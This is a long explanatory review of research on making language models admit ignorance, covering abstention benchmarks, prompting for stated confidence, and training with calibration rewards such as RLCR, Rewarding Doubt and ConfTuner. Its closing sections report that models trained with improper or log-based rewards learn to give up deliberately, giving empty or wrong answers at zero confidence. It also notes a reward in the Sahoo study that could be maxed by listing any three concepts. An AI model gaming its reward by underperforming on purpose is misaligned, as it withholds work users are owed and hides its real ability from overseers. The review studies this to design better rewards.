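Burns tested six models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, on 12 benchmarks. On half of the benchmarks, every model had a negative average. The highest average was 0.19, which Llama 3.1 8B scored on the exam-style benchmark MMLU with 67.8% accuracy. Burns reads the negative scores as a strong tendency to hallucinate, but they are weak evidence of overconfidence. A model that honestly gave 25% to each of four options would not be overconfident, yet it would score −0.5, only because it put nothing on "I don't know".

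### Giving a reason for not knowing

A user who gets no answer may want to know whether to rephrase the question or look elsewhere. UA-Bench, a benchmark of more than 3,500 questions by Ren and colleagues, therefore asks models either to answer or to choose between two labels, "Data Uncertain" when the question is at fault and "Model Uncertain" when the model lacks the ability to answer it.

For each label, Ren and colleagues calculate an F1 score, which combines the share of relevant cases the model catches with the share of its uses of the label that are correct. F1 grades labels rather than probabilities and isn't a proper score. A model could get 100% for both labels by declining every answerable question, including those it could solve, so Ren and colleagues report accuracy separately.

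They conclude that the 18 models from 2024 and 2025 that they tested are reasonably good at spotting flawed questions and worse at admitting their own limits. The first finding needs some caution, because a model that blamed the question every time would get an F1 of 67% for "Data Uncertain", and most models scored between 60% and 75% on the knowledge questions. The failures on "Model Uncertain" are clearer. On reasoning problems, the largest Qwen3 model scored 85% for that label, but the version trained to reason at length before answering scored zero, despite slightly higher accuracy.

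Models mistook missing information in a question for their own failure, and also made the opposite mistake. One problem gives Marissa's chocolate-making rate only relative to Ruiz's, which it never states. Models often treated the missing rate as something they had failed to work out. Another question asks which joke someone removed from Wikipedia's "Dragon" page on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but models that didn't know it often called the question vague.

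Ren and colleagues also trained two small models on mathematics problems, some of which they had made much harder or stripped of necessary information. A right answer or the right label earned 1 point, "Model Uncertain" on an ordinary problem earned 0, and any other response lost 1. When a model knows a problem is ordinary, this scoring rewards answering only if the model is more than 50% confident. But "Model Uncertain" earns 1 point on the problems made harder, so a model that can't tell these from ordinary problems has an extra reason to decline. On reasoning problems, the F1 for "Model Uncertain" rose from 23% to 54% in one model and from 19% to 61% in the other, with no loss of accuracy. The F1 also rose on knowledge questions, which the training had not included.

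Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models*, has the model fill in a form instead of answering. In it, the model describes the gap in its knowledge, lists the concepts it would need, proposes a search query and states how confident it is of its ignorance. Sahoo had a 14-billion-parameter model write 7,347 questions that each combine two fields, such as biology and economics, then trained the same model to fill in the form for them.

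Half of the training reward depends on how closely the wording of the search query matches a reference list of concepts. Another 30% depends on how many concepts the model lists, and the model could earn all of it by naming any three, whether or not it lacked them. The remaining 20% depends on valid formatting. The reward ignores the model's stated confidence, so it is not a proper scoring rule and gives the model no reason to report its confidence honestly.

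Training taught the model the format. On 735 new questions, 99.5% of its forms were valid, and nearly all listed at least four concepts. But on 100 questions that Sahoo used to compare the model's output before and after training, the average word overlap with the reference concepts rose only from 0.042 to 0.044, and it improved on just 27 of them. Sahoo did not test whether the search queries led to correct answers, or whether the model would also fill in a certificate of ignorance for a question it could answer.

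## Prompting experiments: asking models to say what they do not know

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it, so they can only change what they ask. The table gives the usual ways to ask a model to say what it does not know. The wordings are shortened versions of the ones Moon used, except in the last row.

| Method | What the prompt contains | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | If you do not know the answer, say "I don't know" | An answer or an abstention |
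| Stated threshold | Abstain if your probability of being correct is below 75% | An answer or an abstention |
| Stated penalty | Right answers earn 1 point, wrong ones lose 3, "I don't know" earns 0 | An answer or an abstention |
| Stated confidence | How likely is it that your answer is correct, from 0 to 100? | A number |
| P(True) | Is the proposed answer correct? A. True, B. False | The probability of the letter for "True" |
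| P(IK) | Do you know the answer to this question? A. Yes, B. No | The probability of the letter for "Yes" |
| Agreement | The same question several times, or in several wordings | The share of replies that match |

Prompts that give the model permission to say it doesn't know, set a confidence threshold, or describe a penalty for wrong answers let the model decide whether to answer. The other methods produce a confidence score, and someone still has to decide how high it must be before they use the answer.

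### Asking for a number

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic, introduced P(True) and P(IK). The P(True) judgments were encouragingly accurate, and improved when the prompt also showed the model many of its own attempts at the question. The researchers trained models to give P(IK), which rose appropriately when the prompt included a relevant source or a hint for a mathematics problem, but was poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

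Those models are several generations old, and later researchers often get P(IK) by prompting alone. Moon calculates both signals from the probabilities a model gives to the two option letters. If "A. True" gets 60% and "B. False" gets 15%, P(True) is 60/75, or 80%. Models can favour one letter regardless of what it stands for, so Moon swaps the options, asks again and averages the two results.

Moon tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), each saved after each of three successive stages of post-training, which gave 12 checkpoints. Half of the 1,000 short factual questions came from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to very obscure. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.66 to 0.83 for P(True) and 0.68 to 0.77 for P(IK). P(IK) did better in four of the 12 checkpoints, even though only P(True)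 has a finished answer to judge.

Stated confidence was much less useful as a number. When forced to answer, these checkpoints got only 35% to 61% of the questions right, but eight of the 12 stated at least 90% confidence in more than nine answers out of ten.

A model's stated confidence can also be close to its accuracy on one test and far above it on another. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, asked ten models for their confidence on several benchmarks. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3 Flash stated 94% on average, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 6 points. On the far harder Humanity's Last Exam, its accuracy was much lower but it still stated 89%, so the gap grew to about 51 points.

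Measuring agreement between a model's answers avoids asking the model to judge itself. The case study by Kalai and colleagues used the simplest version, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers differ. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) tested agreement across wordings. It tested 16 older models, none larger than 7 billion parameters, on facts such as where a person died, each in five phrasings with a fixed list of possible answers. The paper took a model's confidence to be the share of phrasings that produced the same answer, which gave poor Brier scores. GPT-2 scored 0.26 or worse, depending on how the final answer was chosen, while always stating 50% would have scored 0.25.

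A model that names KOMO-TV five times out of five gets 100% on this measure, however unsure it was each time. Kissling and colleagues got much better results by averaging the probabilities the model gave its chosen answer across the five phrasings, counting zero for any phrasing where it chose something else. For Gemma 7B, the largest model, this lowered the Brier score from 0.124 to 0.083. The method takes five times as much computing as a single phrasing, and it needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. These models also picked from a list, so the result may not carry over to a chatbot that writes its answers freely.

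### Payoffs and principles

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, put three requests into one prompt. They ask the model to state its confidence, announce points for each outcome, and add five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. If a right answer earns *a*, a wrong one loses *b* and abstaining earns *g*, then answering pays when

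p > (g + b)/(a + b),

which here gives a threshold of 70%.

After each abstention, the I-CALM study repeated the question and required a best guess, to check whether the model had withheld answers it would have got wrong. Its measure of targeting is the share of would-be errors withheld minus the share of would-be right answers withheld. With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its errors and 19% of its right answers, scoring 0.44. Abstaining at random would score about zero.

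The table shows targeting on PopQA, with the share of questions answered in brackets. The middle column includes only the answers with the highest stated confidence, as many as the model gave under I-CALM.

| Model | Permission to say "I don't know" | Cut-off on stated confidence | I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.35 (29%) | 0.48 (56%) | 0.44 (56%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.31 (70%) | 0.33 (71%) | 0.38 (71%) |
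| Llama 3 8B | 0.01 (0.2%) | 0.28 (45%) | 0.49 (45%) |

Simply permitting models to say they did not know had very different effects across models. Gemini still answered most questions, while Llama answered about one in 500. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved targeting by an average of 28.7% over the confidence cut-off, but results varied widely by model. Targeting rose by 78% for Llama and 16% for Gemini, and fell by 8% for GPT-5 mini.

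Removing one part at a time from GPT-5 mini's prompt showed that each part helped. Without the points, the model answered 76% of questions instead of 56%, and the share of its answers that were wrong rose from 36% to 43%. Without the request for confidence, it answered only 25% of questions and withheld many answers it would have got right. Leaving out the principles lowered targeting from 0.44 to 0.38.

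Zong and colleagues then multiplied each payoff by 100, one at a time, using a prompt without the principles. The values in the second column below come from the formula above.

| Right / wrong / abstain | Threshold implied | Wrong among answered | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 41.8% | 90% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 44.5% | 94% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 42.5% | 91% |
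| +1 / −1 / +40 | never answer | 28.5% | 68% |

They conclude that the reward for abstaining matters far more than the penalty for errors. A penalty of 100 points should have stopped almost all answers, but it changed hardly anything. The larger reward made the model more cautious, though its behaviour was still far from rational. When abstaining earns 40 points and a right answer earns 1, the model should never answer, yet it still gave two thirds of the right answers it had.

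This test used only GPT-5 mini. For Gemini and Llama, adding the principles improved targeting more than adding a reward for abstaining did, so the best prompt wording seems to depend on the model.

### One line in the prompt against the threshold itself

Moon separated the effect of offering abstention from the effect of the threshold. The basic prompt used Kalai and colleagues' open rubric. A second version added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average abstention rate of the 12 checkpoints on 500 of the questions.

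| | No rule | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by only −0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, when it should have raised it. A researcher who tested only the 75% threshold could easily conclude that the models were obeying the threshold, when they were mostly reacting to a sentence about how to reply.

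Other wording changes also affected abstention more than the threshold did. With the threshold at 75%, one paraphrase of the rule produced 35% abstention and another produced 10%. Telling the model it could say "I don't know", without giving a threshold, produced 55%. Asking for a reply of a few words produced 9%, so the added line probably didn't work just by making replies short.

Abstention had almost no room to rise once it reached 93%, but raising the threshold also had little effect on models that abstained less often. Of the other open models Moon tested, four abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the added line, and raising the threshold increased their abstention by 3.4 points at most.

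Abstaining at every threshold could also be consistent if the model assigned nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right. The final version of OLMo 3 abstained on 483 of 500 questions at the 50% threshold, and when forced to answer those questions it was right 32% of the time, so such low estimates would not be absurd. But when asked, it gave a confidence of at least 90% for 93% of its answers, which is hard to reconcile with those estimates.

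### Inconsistent decisions

Moon also counted the questions that a model declined at one threshold but answered at a higher one, using five thresholds from 50% to 99% and the prompt without the added line. These reversals occurred on 13.5% of questions on average. The rate was 30% to 40% for the three OLMo 3 checkpoints and below 9% for the other nine.

These figures don't directly measure how often a model misapplies the rule. A stricter threshold in the prompt could itself change how sure a model is of its answer, and small changes in a prompt can change a close decision. With the added line, and over three thresholds instead of five, reversals fell to between 0.2% and 7.6%. This is weak evidence of good judgment, because a model that abstains on nearly everything has few chances to contradict itself.

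### Giving the model its probability

A model might ignore the threshold because it cannot estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Moon tested this by supplying the probability, so that the model only had to compare it with the threshold. On 50 questions, the prompt showed the model its own earlier answer, stated that the answer had, for example, a 70% chance of being correct, gave the rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain.

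A model that states a probability of 70% should give its answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when the threshold is 90%. At 40% it should abstain under both thresholds, and at 95% it should answer under both. Moon measured how much the model's probability of choosing "give" fell between the lower and higher thresholds in cases where the right choice changes, then subtracted the fall in cases where it doesn't. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0.

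The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. A model that put its cut-offs in the right places but switched gradually from abstaining to answering would also score well below 1. Moon calculates 0.22 for one such model and 0.05 for a more gradual one, so a low score alone doesn't prove that a model ignores the threshold. But the cut-offs were wrong too. OLMo 3's final version was as likely to answer as to abstain at a stated probability of 55% when the threshold was 50%, and at only 68% when the threshold was 90%. In Tulu 3, raising the threshold lowered this point.

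Some models also seem to have discounted the probability stated in the prompt. The choices of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 depended about as much on their own P(True) for the answer as on the stated probability, so a poor score doesn't clearly show that they can't compare a probability with a threshold. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the stated probability, so its result is better evidence of that failure.

Models did better when Moon removed the question and answer and described only an abstract quiz. Their average score rose to 0.18, and one Tulu 3 checkpoint reached 0.51. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 even with the question present. But when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, their abstentions on ordinary questions rose by only about 3 points, so being able to use a supplied probability was not enough to make them apply the rule to their own answers.

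### Larger models and stated stakes

Studies have found that larger models respond more to the stakes, though seldom enough. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave six models from the GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 families multiple-choice questions with the points stated. In the most clear-cut case, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could only lower a model's score. The models refused just 6% to 42% of the science questions. When offered a pure gamble on the same terms instead, they refused 93% to 99% of the time.

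Wu and colleagues infer that the models can reason about expected points but fail to do so while also answering a question and judging their confidence. They therefore split the work into three prompts, one each for answering, estimating confidence, and deciding. With a penalty of 8 points, the average score per science question was −3.5 with a single prompt that stated the stakes and −1.3 with three prompts. Listing the same steps within one prompt barely helped. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also did better with separate prompts, so extended reasoning hadn't removed the problem in those early 2025 systems.

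Even −1.3 is worse than the zero scored by refusing every question. Splitting the task also did harm at low stakes. When a right answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, even a random guess among four options was worth making, but models sometimes refused. In one sampled reply to the high-stakes version, the model made a similar mistake, declining on the grounds that the possible loss was too large. With 95% confidence and a penalty of 8, answering was worth 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 points on average.

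In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple choice and tested four models on them. GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to answer. When given a fifth option for cases where no answer looked clearly correct, it chose that option 56.6% of the time, and its errors fell from 36.3% to 13.4% of all questions. Its right answers also fell by more than half, so its accuracy on the questions it still answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

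The researchers then told models to consult an all-knowing "oracle" whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. Larger models abstained more as the threshold rose. But Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so GPT-4o should have answered every question at that threshold.

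The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on about a third above that. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases, and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. This shows that a suitable prompt exists, but the researchers picked it because it produced the response they wanted to study, so the result is weak evidence of how Gemma would respond to a rule written by a user.

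Wang and colleagues found that models barely responded to announced penalties for wrong answers. Their test, RiskEval, varies the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points, which raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 9% to 99%. The ten models tested, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, rarely abstained at any penalty, and their stated confidence stayed about the same. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made little difference.

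The prompts may explain part of the difference between these studies. Kumaran and colleagues state the threshold as a percentage and offer abstention as a numbered option. RiskEval states only a penalty, so the model has to work out the threshold, and its prompt mentions abstaining but then asks for the model's "best answer". But the studies also use different models and questions, and none varied the prompt alone across the same set of large models.

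### Applying the threshold outside the model

The program described earlier, rather than the model, decides whether to release an answer, and does so only if the answer's adjusted P(True) meets the threshold. Moon makes the adjustment using questions with known answers, replacing each P(True) value with the share of similar cases that were right and never letting that share fall as P(True) rises. Without the adjustment, applying a 75% threshold scored worse than abstaining on every question.

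In the next table, the first figure in each pair is for the models' own choices with the "I abstain" line, and the second is for the program. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *t*. The last column shows what a perfect judge of the models' answers would gain.

| Threshold | Questions answered | Right among answered | Gain over always abstaining | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
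| 50% | 7% / 46% | 82% / 71% | 0.025 / 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 75% | 9% / 17% | 84% / 82% | 0.008 / 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 90% | 8% / 4% | 81% / 89% | −0.005 / 0.001 | 0.047 |

At 50%, the program gains almost four times as much as the models do, probably because it answers far more questions, not because it chooses them better. When Moon had P(True) pick as many answers as the model had given, P(True) was right slightly more often, but the difference could easily have been chance. At 75%, the difference between the two methods is too small to tell which is better, and the program gains only about a tenth of what a perfect judge would.

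These results rely on an adjustment that Moon made using the test questions themselves. When Moon made the adjustment on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, it failed to transfer. The program answered 29% of questions at the 75% threshold and got only about half of those right, so it would have scored better by abstaining on everything. When the adjustment was transferred from PopQA to TriviaQA, the program was too cautious but still beat the models at the 50% threshold.

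The adjustment never changes the order of the answers, so the program's ranking was the same before and after the move. The cut-off failed because a given P(True) corresponded to a lower success rate on PopQA's more obscure facts than on trivia. Kadavath and colleagues had found the same problem with P(IK) in 2022. Anyone using an external threshold therefore needs checked answers to questions like the ones people will ask.

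Wang and colleagues got a similar benefit by applying the threshold to the models' stated confidence without adjusting it. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's score, measured as points divided by one plus the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models improved but still scored below zero because they were too often highly confident and wrong.

### Deciding what counts as an abstention

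These results depend on which replies the grader counts as abstentions. Moon's main grader was a language model that judged whether the reply as a whole attempted an answer. A second, rule-based grader counted a reply as an abstention only if its first sentence contained a phrase such as "I don't know", "not sure" or "unknown".

The fixed rule misses a reply that discusses the subject for three sentences without committing to an answer. It would also count a correct answer of *Unknown*, the film, as an abstention. On 240 random replies, the language model agreed with Moon's checked labels 97% of the time and the fixed rule 84%.

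Without the "I abstain" line, the main grader counted about 20% of replies as abstentions at the 75% threshold, and more than a third of these had no such phrase in the first sentence. For OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, almost none of the replies counted as abstentions had one, so those models hardly ever abstained under the fixed rule. For OLMo 3's final version, the same rule raised the share of questions with inconsistent decisions from 40% to 54%.

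The choice of grader can reverse a conclusion. Moon checked whether models answered more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. They answered 6 percentage points more often according to the main grader, but 3 points less often according to the fixed rule.

Moon also compared the models' abstentions with an equal number chosen by lowest P(True), to see which withheld more right answers. On the four checkpoints where the comparison was possible with both graders, the models' own abstentions withheld more right answers, by about 10 per 100 abstentions under the main grader and about 30 under the fixed rule. These models therefore seem to have made imperfect use of the information in P(True), but the two graders differ too much to estimate the size of the loss.

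Adding the "I abstain" line removed most of this ambiguity, and the two graders then disagreed on only 0.4% of replies. But the line also changes how often models abstain, so researchers can't add it just to make grading easier. Multiple-choice tests don't require graders to interpret free text, but choosing the option to abstain can still mean different things. In the first test by Kumaran and colleagues, the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, although all of them did. A model's choice of the fifth option may therefore have indicated a faulty question rather than ignorance of the answer.

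Unfinished replies can also distort scores. Moon limited most replies to 256 tokens, and one early SmolLM3 checkpoint ran past the limit on 99% of questions at the 75% threshold. The main grader counted many of the cut-off replies as abstentions. As a result, this checkpoint scored above zero, mostly because its replies were cut off before they reached an answer. All 12 of the main checkpoints scored below zero under the same rule.

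## Training experiments: rewarding calibrated confidence and abstention

A developer who can retrain a model can teach it to admit ignorance instead of asking it to in every prompt. One way is to train it on examples, which R-Tuning, a method from 2024, builds around the apparent boundary of the model's knowledge, according to Terven and colleagues. In methods of this type, researchers test the model on many questions, keep the correct answer as the target where the model seems to know it, and substitute an expression of doubt where it doesn't. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rewarding Doubt* that the quality of such labels limits a model trained to copy them. Most of the newer experiments instead let the model judge itself and reward it when the judgment turns out well.

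### Asking a model whether it knows

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, put each trivia question to the model in two separate conversations. In one they ask for the answer, and in the other they ask only whether the model knows it. The model earns 1 point for a right answer, and another if its "yes" or "no" matches whether the answer was right. If *p* is the probability of being right, saying "yes" earns 2p points on average, and saying "no" earns p + (1 − p) = 1. The model therefore scores higher on average by saying "yes" when *p* is above 50%.

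A right answer earns a point, so a wrong answer never earns more than a right one, and the model gains nothing by answering every question wrongly and saying "no" each time.

Park and colleagues make copies of a model with small random changes to its parameters, score every copy on both questions, move the original towards the copies that did best, and repeat. This training raised AUROC to about 0.75 in three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the middle-sized model had started at 0.60. The gains carried over to a prompt, not used in training, that let the model reply "I don't know". With that prompt, agreement between abstaining and not knowing rose from 60% to 78% in the middle-sized model.

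Park and colleagues also tested whether the model was just recognising familiar subjects. They taught the smallest model facts from invented stories, then trained it to judge its knowledge of real trivia. On the invented facts, this training raised d′, which measures how well the model distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't (0 is chance and about 1 is moderate), from 0.20 to 0.65. They conclude that the model consults its internal state. But the accuracy of its "yes" and "no" replies about whether it knew the answer fell from 54% to 49%. The model answered 51.1% of these questions correctly, so saying "no" every time would have been accurate 48.9% of the time. It seems to have said "no" almost every time, in which case the higher d′ is based on very few "yes" replies.

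### A reward for the answer and the confidence together

A "yes" or "no" shows only whether a model's confidence is above or below 50%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) instead uses RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), in which the model reasons about the question, gives an answer, discusses what might be wrong with it and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q².

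If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as in the derivation of proper scoring rules. The expected reward is then

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

For any given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p, which gives p². If it must choose between two answers with 60% and 40% chances of being right, the first earns 0.36 on average and the second 0.16. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero earns nothing.

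The log score is also proper, but it doesn't work as well here as the Brier score, because a deliberately wrong answer can earn more than an honest attempt. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and the log loss is subtracted. A model that honestly states 50% confidence then has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0. The table shows an honest model's expected reward when different losses are subtracted.

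| Chance of being right | Brier loss (RLCR) | Brier loss, doubled | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the log loss, a model does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer when its best answer is less than about 65% likely to be right. With the doubled Brier loss, the threshold is 50%.

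To see why, suppose a model states 1% confidence. Under the log score, it gets 1 − 4.61 = −3.61 if its answer is right and −0.01 if it is wrong, so it scores worse for being right. Under RLCR, it gets about 0.02 if it is right and slightly less than zero if it is wrong. Damani and colleagues prove the general condition that, at every stated confidence q, the loss for a right answer can exceed the loss for a wrong one by no more than the bonus for being right. For the Brier score, the excess is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 point is exactly enough. For the log score, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is enough.

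But RLCR gives models only a weak incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising an answer's chance of being right from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075 to the expected reward, p², compared with 0.05 when the reward depends on correctness alone. Raising it from 90% to 95% adds 0.0925 to p².

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question comes with several paragraphs, and answering it requires combining facts from two of them. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the training questions and both from another third. For comparison, they also trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for correctness alone, and trained a second model to judge the resulting model's answers.

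The next table gives their results on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present. The number after each slash is the average over six other tests of trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten bands of confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% / 53.3% | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.53 / 0.40 |
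| Rewarded for correctness | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.46 |
| The same, judged by a second model | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 56.2% | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.03 / 0.21 |

A model rewarded only for correctness stated at least 90% confidence in almost every answer, and its confidence figures carried no information about which answers were right. The model trained with RLCR gave nearly perfectly calibrated figures on the kind of question it had trained on, and lost less than one point of accuracy. On unfamiliar tests its figures were still off by 21 points on average, though no other method did better.

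The reward accounts for most of the improvement in calibration. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip discussing what might be wrong, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Adding that discussion to the model rewarded only for correctness reduced its error slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

RLCR's advantage was smaller in mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems, it had about the same accuracy as the model rewarded for correctness (72.7% against 72.9%) and a lower calibration error (0.10 against 0.26). But the second model, which judged answers, had the same calibration error as RLCR and was much better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67). RLCR outperformed it only on subjects outside mathematics.

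Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ran RLCR again on mathematics and found a larger loss of accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR lowered calibration error from 0.40 to 0.22, but accuracy was 54.8%, compared with 56.9% after a reward for correctness alone. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy was 52.1% instead of 59.5%. The theorem guarantees no loss of accuracy only for the best possible policy, and training may stop well short of that policy.

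Their own method has the model state a second confidence level in its reasoning. When the answer is right, the reward falls as the gap between the two levels grows, and when it is wrong, the reward falls as the level stated in the reasoning rises. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and reduced calibration error a little further. The extra terms make the reward improper, though. If they had the same weight as the Brier loss, a model with a 50% chance of being right would maximize its expected reward by stating 40%. Some of the improvement could therefore come from training the model to understate its confidence, which would offset its overconfidence.

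### Training only the confidence

A developer can also avoid deliberate errors by leaving the answer out of the training. Bani-Harouni and colleagues have the model answer first and treat that answer as fixed. The model then states its confidence from 0 to 10, and they reward only this confidence, using the log score. Since the training signal doesn't favour one answer over another, the model can't raise its reward by answering badly, and the log score is safe to use without a bonus for correctness. They treat 0 and 10 as slightly less than certain to keep the penalty finite.

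Training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA reduced its calibration error from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. A probe trained on the original model's activations was just as well calibrated but had a lower AUROC, 0.82. On multiple-choice medical questions, which the training had not included, the model's calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11 and its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On common-sense questions, its AUROC also improved, but its calibration error stayed at about 0.29.

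Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, also train only the confidence, and they do it without reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model states one figure, such as 80%, and learns from the reward for that figure. ConfTuner reads the probability that the model gives to every figure from 0 to 100 at the moment it is about to state one. If *qᵢ* is the probability of stating *i* percent, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

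sum over i of qᵢ × (y − i/100)².

The loss is the Brier score the model would get on average if it stated its confidence many times. The confidence figure closest to the true chance of being right has the lowest expected Brier score, so the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on that figure. If two thirds of similar answers are right, the model minimizes the loss by always saying 67%.

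Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA. Calibration error on new HotpotQA questions fell from 0.48 to 0.04 in Llama and from 0.68 to 0.10 in Ministral, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 in Qwen. Averaged over HotpotQA and four other datasets, it fell by more than half in Llama and Ministral and by about a quarter in Qwen. Reporting confidence honestly minimizes the expected value of a proper loss for every model, but it is evidently easier for some models to learn than for others.

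| Method | What it scores | What training adjusts | Why a wrong answer doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Correctness minus Brier loss | The whole reply | The point for being right covers the extra loss |
| Rewarding Doubt | Log score of the stated confidence | The confidence | The answer comes first and stays fixed |
| ConfTuner | Brier loss averaged over all possible figures | The confidence | The answer comes first and stays fixed |

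Damani and colleagues tested how much holding the answer fixed matters when training a model's confidence. They took a model already trained for correctness and rewarded it only for a low Brier score. When the reward could affect the whole reply, accuracy fell to zero, because the model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. When the reward could affect only the discussion and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%. Calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.08 in that case, worse than RLCR's 0.03, which suggests some benefit in learning to answer and to judge the answer at the same time.

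### When models give up on purpose

A model may not discover that its reward favours wrong answers. Damani and colleagues first tried the log version of their reward on an artificial task, in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. Nobody can do this reliably, and the model soon gave an invalid prediction with zero confidence nearly every time. With the Brier version, it kept making valid predictions and was right 34% of the time. On HotpotQA, the log version did little harm, with accuracy of 59.5% compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. But these test questions included both relevant paragraphs, so they couldn't show whether the model had learned to give up on questions with paragraphs missing.

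In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (July 2026), Tan, Lin and colleagues showed that models do learn to give up when trained on ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B with different rewards on two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath, and two versions of HotpotQA. In the modified version, they removed two sources at random from each question and counted the question as harder if the missing sources were relevant. The table shows accuracy after training. Every reward in it includes a point for a correct answer.

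| Test questions | Correctness only | Minus Brier loss (RLCR) | Minus doubled Brier loss | Minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 66% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| BigMath, easy | 95% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| BigMath, hard | 32% | 31% | 32% | 27% |
| Modified HotpotQA, easy | 63% | 63% | 53% | 20% |
| Modified HotpotQA, hard | 21% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| DeepMath, easy | 53% | 51% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepMath, hard | 42% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

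Much of this follows from the break-even points of 50% and 65%. On DeepMath, the model's chance of being right was usually below these points or not far above them, and it gave up on every question. On the modified HotpotQA, it gave up more often as the questions got harder, and more often with the log loss, which has the higher break-even point. On BigMath and the standard HotpotQA, it was right often enough that answering had a higher expected reward than giving up.

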